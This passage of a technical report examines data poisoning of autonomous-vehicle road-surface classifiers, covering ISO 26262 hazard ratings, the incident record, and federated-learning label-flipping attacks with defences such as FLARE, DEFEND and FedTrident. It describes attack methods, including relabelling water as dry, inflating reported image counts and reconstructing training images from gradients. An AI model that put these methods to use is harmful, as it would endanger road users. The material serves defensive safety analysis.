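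Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, found no known incidents of poisoning against autonomous vehicles in the media or in earlier research. They also considered a poisoned model unlikely to reach production, because poisoning reduces performance so much. By "poisoning" they mean here attacks that lower accuracy in general. They treat backdoors separately and call them the more severe vulnerability, because the model performs well until the trigger appears and developers can easily overlook the attack. The flipped water labels fall between these two cases. They reduce performance, but if water makes up 2% of the test images, the fall in source recall from 80% to 50% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. Poor performance would therefore keep the poisoned model in the running case out of production only if someone checks water separately.

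Fernández Llorca and colleagues also grade how close each attack has come to real traffic. Level I means the attack was shown on the same kind of algorithm in an unrelated task, level II on a driving task, and level III on a vehicle or testbed. Level IV means a vulnerability was reported in a car on the road. None of the six poisoning and backdoor entries in their table is at level IV. Five are at level II, and the sixth, a backdoor in lane detection, reached level III on a small test vehicle.

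### The incident record

In 2021, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* that work on attacks against AI in vehicles consisted of theory and controlled experiments. The record had hardly changed by early 2026. The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), which EU member states prepared with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported no recorded attacks directly on the AI systems in vehicles.

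The same assessment nevertheless lists tampering during training among its 14 top risks, out of 107. In the scenario, a hostile country alters an automated driving system during training so that it misreads the road in particular situations abroad, or acts as a weapon at a chosen moment or on command. National experts rated the impact critical and the likelihood medium. All 14 top risks have this combination, the highest any risk received, so the rating does not show that poisoning is more likely than, say, an attack on the battery.

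That rating also does not transfer directly to the running case. The group is mainly concerned with suppliers that a government can pressure. Such a supplier may already have access to the training process, which would give it 0 points for window of opportunity. A sophisticated backdoor could still score high for time and expertise, but a government can supply both. A bribed annotator has less access and a weaker motive.

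So far, criminals seem to prefer other attacks to training-data poisoning. Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation*, a summary of the security company Upstream's annual report, gives 494 publicly reported cyber incidents in the automotive and mobility sector in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. Ransomware accounted for 44% of them, and 68% involved data breaches. The summary mentions training-data poisoning as a risk but describes no case. This is consistent with criminals seeking money, which they can get from stolen data and locked computers but not from a perception error. However, back-end servers and their interfaces were the main point of exposure, and a manufacturer may well keep its training data on similar machines.

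The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that they are rare if nobody would notice one. The NIS Cooperation Group says that an attack on a vehicle's AI would be hard to prove and to attribute. After a crash in the rain, investigators would find that the car drove too fast into water, but they would need the training data to find out why. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call for specialised reporting of AI security incidents. Without such reporting, a manufacturer that found flipped labels might correct them and tell no one.

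For *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers and introduced qualitative measures of the exposure and severity of potential attacks. These measures are different from HARA's E and S, which describe a driving situation and an injury, so an analyst cannot use them to look up an ASIL. Grosse and Alahi conclude that the field needs more realistic security evaluations and more research on attacks at training time, which is a reason to be cautious about any firm estimate of likelihood. Both also worked on the survey, the 2024 review by Fernández Llorca and colleagues, and the call for better reporting, so these four sources are less independent than they appear.

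The absence of recorded incidents is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. Suppose that 20 manufacturers have each trained perception models for 10 years without a recorded case, for a total of 200 manufacturer-years. If every poisoning became known, the statistical rule of three would put the yearly chance per manufacturer below 3/200, or 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That limit would rise to 15% if only one poisoning in ten became known.

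The imaginary manufacturer with 100,000 cars has a clean classifier that misreads water at dangerous places 9 times a year, and flipped labels would add another 105. Poisoning therefore contributes more to the expected number of misreadings than the clean model's own errors if its yearly chance is above 9/105, or about 9%. If the limit on that chance is 1.5%, the manufacturer would do better to spend its money on ordinary errors, but if the limit is 15%, it could not tell which problem was bigger.

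## Controllability: who can still prevent the harm, and the resulting ASIL

When the classifier reports the flooded dip as dry road, someone may still see the water and react in time to prevent a crash. ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through "the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with the help of external measures (those separate from the item).

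The US road-safety agency NHTSA counts the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle among the persons involved. In the running case, a passenger can shout a warning but usually cannot brake. Someone standing beside a broken-down car may jump clear if they notice that the approaching car is not slowing down. An oncoming driver has very little time to react if the car aquaplanes into the opposite lane. The controllability rating therefore depends mostly on the car's own driver.

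An event is C1 if at least 99% of average drivers or other road users would avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% but fewer than 99% would, and C3 if fewer than 90% would. These limits are hard to verify by experiment. Even if every driver in a trial avoids the crash, it takes 29 drivers to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all drivers would do so, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing the same for 99% takes 299 drivers. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) explains that in practice manufacturers may rely on the judgement of experienced testers, supported by statistics.

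### Driver assistance, takeover requests and driverless cars

SAE's automation levels differ in what the driver must do. At Level 1, the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system does not rely on a driver under certain conditions, and at Level 5 it does not rely on one under any conditions.

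NHTSA's analysis of lane centering, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, shows how this affects the ratings. If the system steers too little and the car leaves the lane, the hazard is ASIL B at Level 1 and at Level 2 with an attentive driver. It is ASIL D at Level 2 with an inattentive driver and at every higher level. With severity at S3 and exposure at E4, ASIL B corresponds to C1 and ASIL D to C3. If the system steers too much, the hazard is ASIL D at every level, even with an attentive driver.

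The analysts rated Level 2 twice because drivers had reportedly misused such systems. They treated inattention as foreseeable misuse, which a manufacturer has to plan for. At Level 3, they chose C3 for an example in which the car steers into oncoming traffic, because an alert may not give the driver enough time to take over.

ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on Levels 4 and 5, so NHTSA's analysts assumed C3 for them, partly because some of these vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals. Schildbach also expects C3 in general from Level 3 upwards, since the person in the car may be unable to drive. If every event is C3, the ASIL varies only with severity and exposure.

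As with steering too little, the driver in the water case can do what the system fails to do. But a driver whose car drifts out of its lane can feel the drift and steer back, whereas at the flooded dip the driver has to brake before anything feels wrong, because braking is too late once the car aquaplanes. C1 would therefore be too optimistic even for an attentive driver.

### When no takeover request comes

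A Level 3 system requests that the driver take over when it detects that it has reached its limits. A camera covered in mud can trigger this request, but a poisoned classifier may output the wrong label "dry" with high confidence. The planner then receives no sign that the label is wrong, and the driver gets no warning.

The model's confidence depends on the kind of poisoning. After label flipping, many of the misread puddles are probably borderline images, on which "dry" may be the top class with a share of only about 0.5. A system that requests a takeover below a share of 0.8 would catch some of these, but would also make many needless requests on ordinary wet roads. A backdoor is harder to catch this way because the model has learned a consistent exception, so "dry" can have a share close to one.

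The driver also gets less information from the car's motion than with many other errors. Pavlitska and colleagues rate implausible outputs, such as false obstacles, as C2 because the driver may be able to regain control. They rate failures that stay hidden during operation as C3 because the driver is unaware of them. A driver can notice the car braking for an obstacle that isn't there, but a car that misses standing water carries on at the same speed, and the first unusual motion may be the loss of grip.

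Evidence on reaction times suggests that drivers have little margin to prevent the harm. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) cites simulator studies in which drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later after less than an hour of automated driving than when driving manually. A disengaged driver may need about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration, but other studies found that a driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road.

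Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h has to slow to 60 km/h before it reaches the water. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, that takes 42 m of full braking. The table adds the distance the car covers before the driver brakes, assuming a driver in manual control reacts in one second.

| Driver | Delay before braking | Distance at which the driver must start to react |
|---|---|---|
| Driving manually | 1 s | 70 m |
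| Watching the road after automated driving | 1.8–2.5 s | 92–111 m |
| Not watching the road | About 10 s | About 320 m |

Even these distances are optimistic, because the delays come from drivers who had something to react to. In the running case, the driver has to notice the water unprompted and then realise that the car will not slow down. Brewer and colleagues add that drivers may not notice worsening tyre grip while the automation is compensating for it, so they may also misjudge how slippery the road is.

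Driver monitoring helps with only part of this problem. Some cars use small forces on the steering wheel as a sign of attention, but Brewer and colleagues doubt that this is enough on its own. They compare it to a railway device that stops the train if the engineer does not respond to a regular prompt. This device has greatly reduced accidents, but some engineers have learned to respond while in a light sleep. Cameras that follow the driver's eyes provide better evidence of attention. But a driver who is looking at the water may still wait for the car to slow itself, especially if it has handled every wet road correctly for months.

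That kind of trust was less of a problem when Brewer and colleagues wrote. In a magazine's test, lane-control systems in several luxury cars switched themselves off at least once per mile on average, which gave drivers a good reason to stay alert. The researchers expected complacency to become a larger concern as the systems improved. Drivers will keep trusting a system after a targeted attack that leaves the rest of the model's performance intact.

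### Whether a run-time monitor lowers the rating

Suppose the manufacturer adds a run-time monitor, a program that compares the label with the rain sensor and slows the car if the two disagree. The monitor might prevent many crashes, but ISO 26262 is open to interpretation on whether this permits lowering the controllability rating from C3 to C2.

On a strict reading, the monitor belongs among the later safety measures. According to Schranner and colleagues, HARA evaluates the item without its internal safety mechanisms. NHTSA likewise left redundant and diverse sensors out of its hazard analysis and included them only in the functional safety concept, the later step where engineers derive requirements from the safety goals. The event at the flooded dip would then remain C3, and the monitor would be one way to meet the resulting safety goal.

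A more generous reading relies on the definition's phrase about external measures. Brewer and colleagues write that other vehicle systems may improve controllability if sufficiently independent, although their own ratings do not assume any such system is present.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose counting a driverless car's own fallback as part of controllability. They define "transferability" as the ability to hand over from the main driving function to a dedicated fallback and reach a safe state before the fault can cause harm. They rate it from T0, a seamless handover, to T3, no usable fallback, and offer it as a supplement to ISO 26262. They also add a measure of how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do, because those people's reactions also count toward controllability.

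Their proposal usefully compares the fallback claimed in the design with the one supported by tests for a particular fault and scene. A developer might claim T1 because the car has a reliable fallback for a broken camera. But if nothing detects the poisoned label, the fallback never starts, and the evidence supports only T3. Shinde and colleagues treat a claim as unsupported when it is two or more classes too good, so the T1 claim would not count here.

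The strict and generous readings conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on where the item ends. A monitor built into the function that adapts the car's speed is part of the item and should not change the rating. A roadside warning light with its own water sensor is outside the item and could reasonably count, at least if such lights are common on the roads in question. Electronic stability control is usually a separate item too, but it needs tyre grip, so it is little help to an aquaplaning car.

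Counting the built-in monitor would also be circular. It would lower the event from C3 to C2 and the safety goal from ASIL C to ASIL B. The monitor's own requirements would then inherit ASIL B, even though the lower rating is justified only if the monitor works. The strict reading avoids this and seems better for any monitor the same manufacturer designs for the same function. NHTSA also recommends repeating the hazard analysis once engineers have chosen their safety measures, since these can create new hazards. For example, a monitor might brake sharply for water that is not there.

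### The completed rating and the safety goal

Severity is S3 because a head-on collision is possible, and exposure is E3 by frequency, based on an estimated 30 patches of standing water a year. VDA's catalogue of driving situations supports this exposure class. Schranner and colleagues report that the catalogue rates driving on a road with a friction coefficient below about 0.5 as E3, and flooded asphalt has a coefficient of about 0.34 to 0.40.

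The check is approximate because low-friction roads also include snow and ice, so standing water alone is rarer. Wet roads in general are more common and could take up more than 10% of driving time in a rainy region, which would be E4. But a merely wet road has a friction coefficient of about 0.6 and does not make the car aquaplane at ordinary speeds. E3 therefore remains a reasonable class for standing water, and it is safer than E2 because ISO 26262 requires analysts to choose the higher class when there is reasonable doubt.

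| Who is driving | Controllability | ASIL with S3 and E3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver with assistance at Level 1 or 2 | C2 | B |
| Level 2 system, driver not watching the road | C3 | C |
| Level 3 system, driver waiting for a takeover request | C3 | C |
| Level 4 or 5 system | C3 | C |

The sums are 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is ASIL B, and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C. The C2 in the first row assumes that at least nine in ten attentive drivers see the water in time and brake without waiting for the car. A manufacturer that cannot support this assumption should use C3 there too. If the car has a Level 2 system and no reliable way to keep drivers attentive, the safety goal has to cover the first and second rows, so it takes ASIL C.

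The safety goal could be:

*While the function is active, the vehicle must not enter standing water at a speed at which it would lose its grip (ASIL C).*

The goal does not mention the camera, the classifier or an attacker, so it applies whatever caused the wrong label. Engineers then derive more specific requirements from it. One for the vehicle might be:

*When the rain sensor detects rain, the vehicle shall keep to a speed that is safe in standing water, unless a source that does not depend on the classifier's training data confirms that the road ahead is free of standing water.*

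With this rule, the vehicle can no longer drive fast in the rain based on the label "dry" alone. It will also drive more slowly on many wet roads that are safe. The rule does not cover a dip that is still flooded after the rain has stopped, so the manufacturer would need a further requirement for that case.

For the data, a requirement might turn the label audit from the STPA analysis into a fixed rule:

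*Before each training run, people who did not label the images shall inspect at least 299 randomly chosen images labelled "dry", and training shall not start if any of them shows standing water.*

The sample size comes from the same calculation as the trial with 299 drivers. If 1% of the images labelled "dry" show water, the sample has only about a 5% chance of missing all of them. In the running case, nearly 11% do, so the sample would contain about 32 of them. Honest labelling mistakes would also stop many training runs. If 4 of 1,000 images labelled "dry" show water, the sample includes at least one of them about three quarters of the time. That is probably acceptable, since those labels need correcting anyway. The check would still miss a clean-label backdoor.

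Both requirements inherit ASIL C from the safety goal. But the data requirement fits awkwardly into ISO 26262, because the standard assigns functional safety requirements to parts of the system or to external measures, and a labelling team is not obviously either. A manufacturer could manage the requirement under ISO/PAS 8800 and still use ASIL C to decide how strictly to enforce it.

### How consistently people and language models assign the ratings

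The ASIL of the running case depends on judgements about which competent analysts can disagree. Starting from S3, E3 and C3, the following changes are all defensible or at least easy to imagine:

| Change in judgement | Ratings | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | S3, E3, C3 | C |
| The analyst expects survivable injuries | S2, E3, C3 | B |
| The analyst rates exposure by duration | S3, E2, C3 | B |
| The analyst assumes an attentive driver | S3, E3, C2 | B |
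| The analyst describes the situation as "wet road" in a rainy region | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| The analyst makes all three of the lower judgements | S2, E2, C2 | QM |

Each of the lower judgements reduces the ASIL by only one level, but together they leave the hazard with no ASIL. Schranner and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ratings vary between analysts, and even for the same analyst at different times. The same research describes pressure to assign lower ASILs, because higher ones make development more expensive. The rule to choose the higher class when in doubt counters this pressure only if the analyst admits to doubt.

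*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 3,000 industrial HARA cases, all concerning one malfunction, unintended drive force. The cases come from workshops held by certified safety engineers. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

That figure probably overstates how well two independent teams would agree. The reviewers had trained together and were checking existing analyses, and the 90% covers written descriptions as well as ratings. Even if 90% agreement held separately for severity, exposure and controllability, and the disagreements were independent, two engineers would agree on all three ratings in only 73% of cases.

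Language models did much worse. Wu and colleagues gave nine of them three solved examples for each case and asked for the ratings. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines how many of a class's cases the model finds with how often the model is right when it assigns that class, and it weights all classes equally, however rare they are. The best scores were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure, 0.216 for controllability and 0.261 for the resulting ASIL. Some of these models, such as GPT-5.5, have successors that may do better.

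Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Across all nine models, the share of cases with an ASIL of A, B or C that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Yet the highest share of correct ASILs, 53.3%, came from a model that had written out its reasoning. Both can happen because many of the cases are QM, so a model can gain accuracy by answering "QM" more often. A manufacturer that chose a model by accuracy alone might therefore choose one that overlooks serious hazards.

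Controllability was the main difficulty in the risk assessment. For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a simple rule that assigns C2 if nobody is driving or the other road user is too close, and C0 otherwise. The rule scored better on controllability than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one example, a car doing 40 km/h is already slowing down when a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, crosses 33 m ahead. The experts chose S3, E4 and C1, which give ASIL B. A model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but chose C3, which raises the result to ASIL D. It apparently based the controllability rating on how bad the collision would be and ignored the room to avoid it.

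Wu and colleagues' view that the models describe hazards better than they rate them holds for naming the people at risk, where the scores were close to perfect. But the best score for describing how the hazardous event comes about was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tended to leave out details such as a slope, the distance to the next vehicle or a slippery surface, which is the hazard itself in the water case.

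An earlier experiment by Abbaspour and colleagues seems more encouraging. Four engineers using a generative AI tool analysed an emergency braking system in 20 hours, while four without it took 100 hours and found fewer hazards. However, the comparison does not cover whether the two groups gave the same hazard the same S, E and C ratings. For now, it seems sensible to let a model suggest hazardous events that engineers may have missed, and to leave the ratings, especially controllability, to people who can explain and defend them.

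## Federated training: when the fleet supplies the data

The manufacturer can follow the rule that someone must inspect 299 images labelled "dry" before each training run only if it has the images. In federated learning, the images stay in the cars and the server receives only model updates. An attacker no longer needs an annotator's password, because any car that takes part in the training supplies labels.

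### One round of training

At the start of round *t*, the server holds the current parameters ω(*t*), called the global model. It draws a random group of vehicles and sends them a copy. Each vehicle *i* trains the copy on its own labelled images, using the same gradient steps as central training, and sends back its version ω*ᵢ*(*t*). The server then averages the versions:

ω(*t* + 1) = Σ *qᵢ* ω*ᵢ*(*t*)

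The weights *qᵢ* add up to one. In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), each weight is *nᵢ*/*n*, where *nᵢ* is the number of images in vehicle *i* and *n* is the total for the round. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, also write the same rule in terms of changes. If Δ*ᵢ* is the difference between what vehicle *i* sent back and what it received, then

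ω(*t* + 1) = ω(*t*) + Σ *qᵢ* Δ*ᵢ*

Each vehicle therefore moves the global model by its own change times its weight.

A poisoned vehicle corrupts its update during local training. Its software changes the label "water" to "dry" on the stored images and then trains as usual. The vehicle otherwise looks normal because it has valid credentials, encrypts its update and returns the right number of parameters. Encryption and signatures protect the update from outsiders, but they don't prevent the sender from poisoning it.

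The vehicle also reports its own image count, *nᵢ*, which it can exaggerate. If 19 honest vehicles have 500 images each and one malicious vehicle claims 9,500, that vehicle gets half the total weight. For this reason, *DEFEND* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) gives every vehicle in a round the same weight.

Their standard test has 100 vehicles, of which 30 are malicious, and the server draws 20 per round. On average six of the 20 are malicious. The chance that a round has none is

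C(70, 20) / C(100, 20) ≈ 0.0003

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* vehicles from *a*. That is about one round in 3,300, so unless the server excludes vehicles along the way, a training run of 60 rounds will almost certainly not include a clean one. In about 3% of rounds, at least half of the vehicles are malicious.

Six of 20 equal weights make up 30% of the average. If all the vehicles had similar images, the effect would be roughly the same as changing 30% of the water labels in a central dataset.

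### What the server can learn from an update

The server could find the false labels easily if it had the images. Privacy law is one reason it doesn't have them. Road images show where a driver has been, and Liu and Papadimitratos mention a tool, GeoSpy, that can estimate within seconds where someone took a photo.

Wei and colleagues describe how someone who obtains a vehicle's update can reconstruct the images used to compute it. The attacker feeds an arbitrary image into the same model, calculates the resulting gradient, and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the stolen one. This works best in early training rounds. The stolen gradient also tends to reveal which label the vehicle used.

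A manufacturer could in principle use this method to check on its own fleet, but that would be the intrusion federated learning is supposed to prevent. The method would probably also work poorly, because each vehicle in the road-surface experiments goes through its images three times in batches of 64 before it sends anything, which mixes many images into one update. Knowing that a vehicle trained on the label "dry" is useful only if the server can also check whether the road was dry.

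### The attack on the road-surface classifier

Liu and Papadimitratos have tested this attack in three studies, each with a new defence: FLARE in 2025, then DEFEND and FedTrident in 2026. All three studies use the Road Surface Classification Dataset, which has a million images from vehicle cameras. For the friction task, they used 58,800 training images and 14,550 test images in six classes from dry to ice, and the malicious vehicles relabelled water as dry. In two other tasks, the attackers relabelled gravel as asphalt and very uneven roads as smooth.

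The researchers divided the images unevenly among the vehicles, so some had many pictures of snow and others hardly any. FLARE and DEFEND used three networks small enough to run on a car's computer: ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B1 and DeiT-Tiny. FedTrident added three more. All the experiments ran in simulation.

The FLARE study simulated 40 vehicles, 12 of them malicious, and drew eight per round. Without a defence, the attack had this effect on ResNet-18 in the friction task:

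| | No attack | Attack, no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Source recall | 76.7% | 50.8% |
| Attack success rate | 6.4% | 45.6% |

As in the invented example of 100 water images, overall accuracy hides most of the damage.

The direction of the effect is clear in every case, but this study's attack success rates, including the 45.6%, may not be comparable with those from other studies. For DeiT-Tiny under the same attack, Liu and Papadimitratos report a source recall of 58.0% and an attack success rate of 49.3%. These add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same water images. Several other pairs in the table also exceed 100%, so Liu and Papadimitratos may have calculated the two rates differently.

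At least one weighted error in the same table is wrong. The weighted error is one minus the weighted accuracy from the label-distance metric. Every weight in that metric is at least 1, so the weighted error can never be lower than the ordinary error. For EfficientNet-B1 in the friction task, the Krum defence has an accuracy of 74.82%, so its ordinary error is 25.18%, but the table gives its weighted error as 24.38%. FedAvg has a higher accuracy, 84.35%, but a weighted error of 37.57%. The two weighted errors appear to have been swapped. One of the study's main results is that the attack raises the weighted error in the friction task by 9.01 points on average, but swapping the values back reduces that rise to about 4.6 points.

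The DEFEND study also repeats some figures. Its undefended results for ResNet-18 on uneven roads match FLARE's to two decimal places, although one experiment had 100 vehicles and the other had 40. Its undefended results for ResNet-18 on friction are identical to those for DeiT-Tiny on road material. At least one set of results in each pair is probably a copying mistake. The EfficientNet-B1 results are safer to use for the friction task. In those results, the attack lowered source recall from 75.7% to 38.1% and raised the attack success rate from 3.4% to 33.0%.

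### Finding poisoned updates in the output layer

All three defences rely on the last layer of the network. By that point, the network has reduced an image to a list of numbers *h*, called features. Each class *c* has its own row of parameters *w*(*c*), which the network multiplies with *h* to get the score for that class. With cross-entropy loss, one training step on one image changes the row by

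β (*y*(*c*) − *p*(*c*)) *h*

where β is the learning rate, *p*(*c*) is the share that the model gives to class *c*, and *y*(*c*) is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for all others.

Suppose a picture of standing water gets shares of 0.70 for "water", 0.20 for "dry" and 0.10 for "wet". The table below gives the change in each row as a multiple of β*h*.

| Row | Label "water" | Label "dry" |
|---|---|---|
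| Water | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Dry | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| Wet | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The false label reverses and enlarges the change in the rows for water and dry, while the row for wet changes exactly as it would with the true label. An attack that relabels water as dry therefore shows up mainly in two of the six rows. Comparing whole networks would make that difference hard to see, because millions of other parameters vary between vehicles for reasons unrelated to an attack.

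FLARE adds up the size of each row's changes across all vehicles in a round and takes the two rows with the largest totals as the source and target classes. It then groups the vehicles by their changes in those two rows and discards the outliers. DEFEND uses a Gaussian mixture model to sort the vehicles into exactly two groups and discards the denser one, because attackers with the same goal are expected to send similar updates. FedTrident also considers how much the direction of a row's change varies between vehicles.

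Older defences do not look for a particular pair of classes. Trimmed mean and median treat each parameter separately and ignore extreme values. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others. When a fleet drives on varied roads, the honest updates are spread out and the malicious ones are close together, so Krum can easily choose an attacker's. The table compares some results for EfficientNet-B1 on the friction task, with 30 malicious vehicles out of 100.

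| Defence | Overall accuracy | Source recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 86.1% | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| None | 80.5% | 38.1% | 33.0% |
| Krum | 64.5% | 4.9% | 69.3% |
| FLARE | 83.5% | 62.0% | 16.1% |
| DEFEND | 84.4% | 80.4% | 5.4% |
| FedTrident | 84.8% | 84.4% | 3.9% |

The model labelled more than twice as many water images "dry" with Krum as with no defence. A manufacturer that added Krum would have made its cars more dangerous.

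FLARE's protection was uneven across models in its own study. It reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to 6.8% for EfficientNet-B1, but only from 49.3% to 40.4% for DeiT-Tiny. The simple median did better on DeiT-Tiny, with a rate of 34.6%.

### Excluding vehicles and removing their past contributions

A server that only discards bad updates has to detect the same attackers again in every round. DEFEND therefore gives each vehicle a rating, which starts at 0.80. The rating rises by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, each time the server accepts the vehicle's update, and falls by 0.20 each time the server flags it. At zero, the server excludes the vehicle permanently. If the server flags an attacker every time it is selected for a round, the attacker is excluded after four selections, or about 20 rounds. FedTrident increases the penalty with each consecutive flag, from 0.15 to 0.30 to 0.45,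 so three flags are enough to exclude such an attacker.

By then, the attacker may already have changed the global model in rounds when the server failed to flag it. To undo this, FedTrident keeps a running total of the changes that it has accepted from each vehicle. When it excludes vehicle *a*, it subtracts that total, divided by the average number of accepted vehicles *M*:

ω ← ω − (1/*M*) Σ Δ*ₐ*(*t*)

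If the server accepted three updates from the attacker and averaged updates from 14 vehicles each time, it subtracts one fourteenth of the sum of the attacker's three updates. Storing a total for each car is practical. ResNet-18 takes up about 43 MB, so a fleet of 100,000 cars would need about 4.3 TB.

The subtraction is an approximation, because it removes the attacker's updates but not their effect on other vehicles' updates. After a poisoned round, honest vehicles start from a model that misclassifies some water images, and their training partly corrects the error. Subtracting the attacker's full contribution afterwards could correct it a second time. This might explain why ResNet-18 with FedTrident recognised 88.0% of the water images under attack, compared with 72.3% when there was no attack and no defence. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so the defended model seems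 to label more images as water and to be less accurate on something else. Over-predicting water errs on the safe side for a car's speed, but the defended model still differs from the one that honest training would have produced.

Liu and Papadimitratos also tested the parts of FedTrident separately. For EfficientNet-B1 in the friction task, detection alone left an attack success rate of 11.0%. Excluding vehicles as well reduced it to 5.3%, and also removing past contributions reduced it to 3.9%. Exclusion accounted for most of the improvement over detection alone, but it also does the most harm if the server misjudges a vehicle.

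In DEFEND and FedTrident, the server also tests each new global model and returns to the previous one if source recall has dropped, or attack success has risen, by more than a threshold of 0.1. FedTrident treats this check as optional because it requires extra computation. A bigger obstacle may be that the check requires correctly labelled images of water from a source other than the fleet.

Attackers can also adapt during training. In one experiment, they relabelled water as wet for the first ten rounds and as dry for the other 50. For EfficientNet-B1 in the friction task, the attack success rate rose to 10.2% against DEFEND and was 2.9% against FedTrident. This is a fairly mild test, since the attackers still flipped every water label they had and didn't try to imitate honest updates.

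### Honest vehicles that look like attackers

Suppose a car is driven in a town with dark, shiny asphalt, which the global model mistakes for water even when it is dry. The car's images of this road are correctly labelled "dry". Training on one of them moves the weight row for "dry" towards the image's features and the row for "water" away from them. A flipped label on an image of a real puddle would cause the same change. The two cases differ in the image, which the server cannot access.

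Excluding this car would lose the examples that could teach the classifier to tell shiny asphalt from water. Excluding a car that drives in a flood-prone valley would be worse, because it may be one of the few with many pictures of deep water. Its updates would stand out for the same reason. Both FLARE's search for outliers and DEFEND's division into two groups could remove such a car, and the classifier would then train on less data from the roads where its errors are most dangerous.

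Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, tested a defence with no attackers present. They divided small photographs of animals and vehicles, rather than roads, among 20 participants. In one version, each participant reported how accurately the global model predicted its labels, and the server gradually excluded those with low accuracy. When the participants' data were very unequal, the server excluded 18.3 of the 20 on average, and the model's accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 57.6% without any defence.

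An honest participant can report low accuracy because it has many examples of a difficult class. AntiFLipper therefore compares each report with the accuracy expected from the participant's mix of classes. Suppose the global model correctly classifies 95% of dry-road images and 70% of water images. A car with 80% water images and 20% dry-road images should report 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%, so only a lower figure is suspicious. With this correction and a check on the direction of each output-layer update, the server excluded no honest participant in the same test.

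The correction would not help the car with shiny asphalt, because it assumes that dry roads are equally easy to recognise in every car's pictures, and this car's are harder. The correction can also help attackers avoid detection. When the data were very unequal and attackers reported the accuracy for their original labels, AntiFLipper found only one of 24 attackers. When data are that unequal, a few participants hold most of the examples of each class. If they are malicious, their own reports largely determine the accuracy that the server expects.

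Other defences also excluded honest participants. When data was moderately unequal and 40% of participants were attackers, a version of Krum that keeps several updates excluded 33% of the honest participants. LFighter, an earlier method that also examines the output layer, excluded only 8% of them but found fewer than half of the attackers.

The evaluations of DEFEND and FedTrident report accuracy and attack success, which indicate little about how many honest vehicles the server excluded. DEFEND's design gives some reason for concern because it uses a two-group Gaussian mixture model, which splits any set of updates in two, even if all of them are honest. Liu and Papadimitratos had recognised this problem in the FLARE study and chose a method that does not fix the number of groups in advance. When 30% of vehicles are malicious, almost every early round includes some of them. But once the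 server has excluded most of them, or if the fleet had very few to begin with, many rounds would contain only honest vehicles, and the server would still discard one of the two groups.

Under DEFEND's rating rule, an honest vehicle's rating tends to fall if the server flags it more than one time in five, because one penalty of 0.20 cancels four rewards of 0.05. If the server flagged it half the time, its rating would fall by an average of 0.075 each time it took part and would reach zero after about 11 times. Each vehicle takes part about 12 times in 60 rounds.

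### How many vehicles an attacker could control

All these results depend on a large share of malicious vehicles. The share was 30% in the standard tests of all three road-surface studies, and none of them tested a nonzero share below 10%. Other researchers make similar assumptions. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) simulated vehicles that train models to recognise malicious safety messages and exchange those models directly with their neighbours, without a server. They flipped labels in 25, 47 or 70 of the 94 vehicles that had data. When the attackers flipped every label, average accuracy fell from 80% to 74%, 66% and 53% respectively, and 53% is close to guessing.

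In a manufacturer's fleet of 100,000 cars, an attacker who controlled 30% of the participants would control 30,000 cars. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker could realistically control only a tiny share of the participants in a large production system, and that simple defences are then enough to protect it. They focused on attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their conclusion may not apply to an attack on one class.

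The road-surface results nevertheless support them to some extent. For EfficientNet-B1 in the friction task, the undefended attack success rate in the DEFEND study grew much faster than the number of attackers:

| Malicious vehicles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 73.0% |

The earlier calculation for flipped labels would suggest this, since most images keep their class until false labels are nearly as common as true ones. If 1% of vehicles were malicious, the effect would probably be too small to measure. The FLARE study found a stronger effect when 20% were malicious, with an attack success rate of 25.1%, but it used fewer vehicles and its success rates are less reliable.

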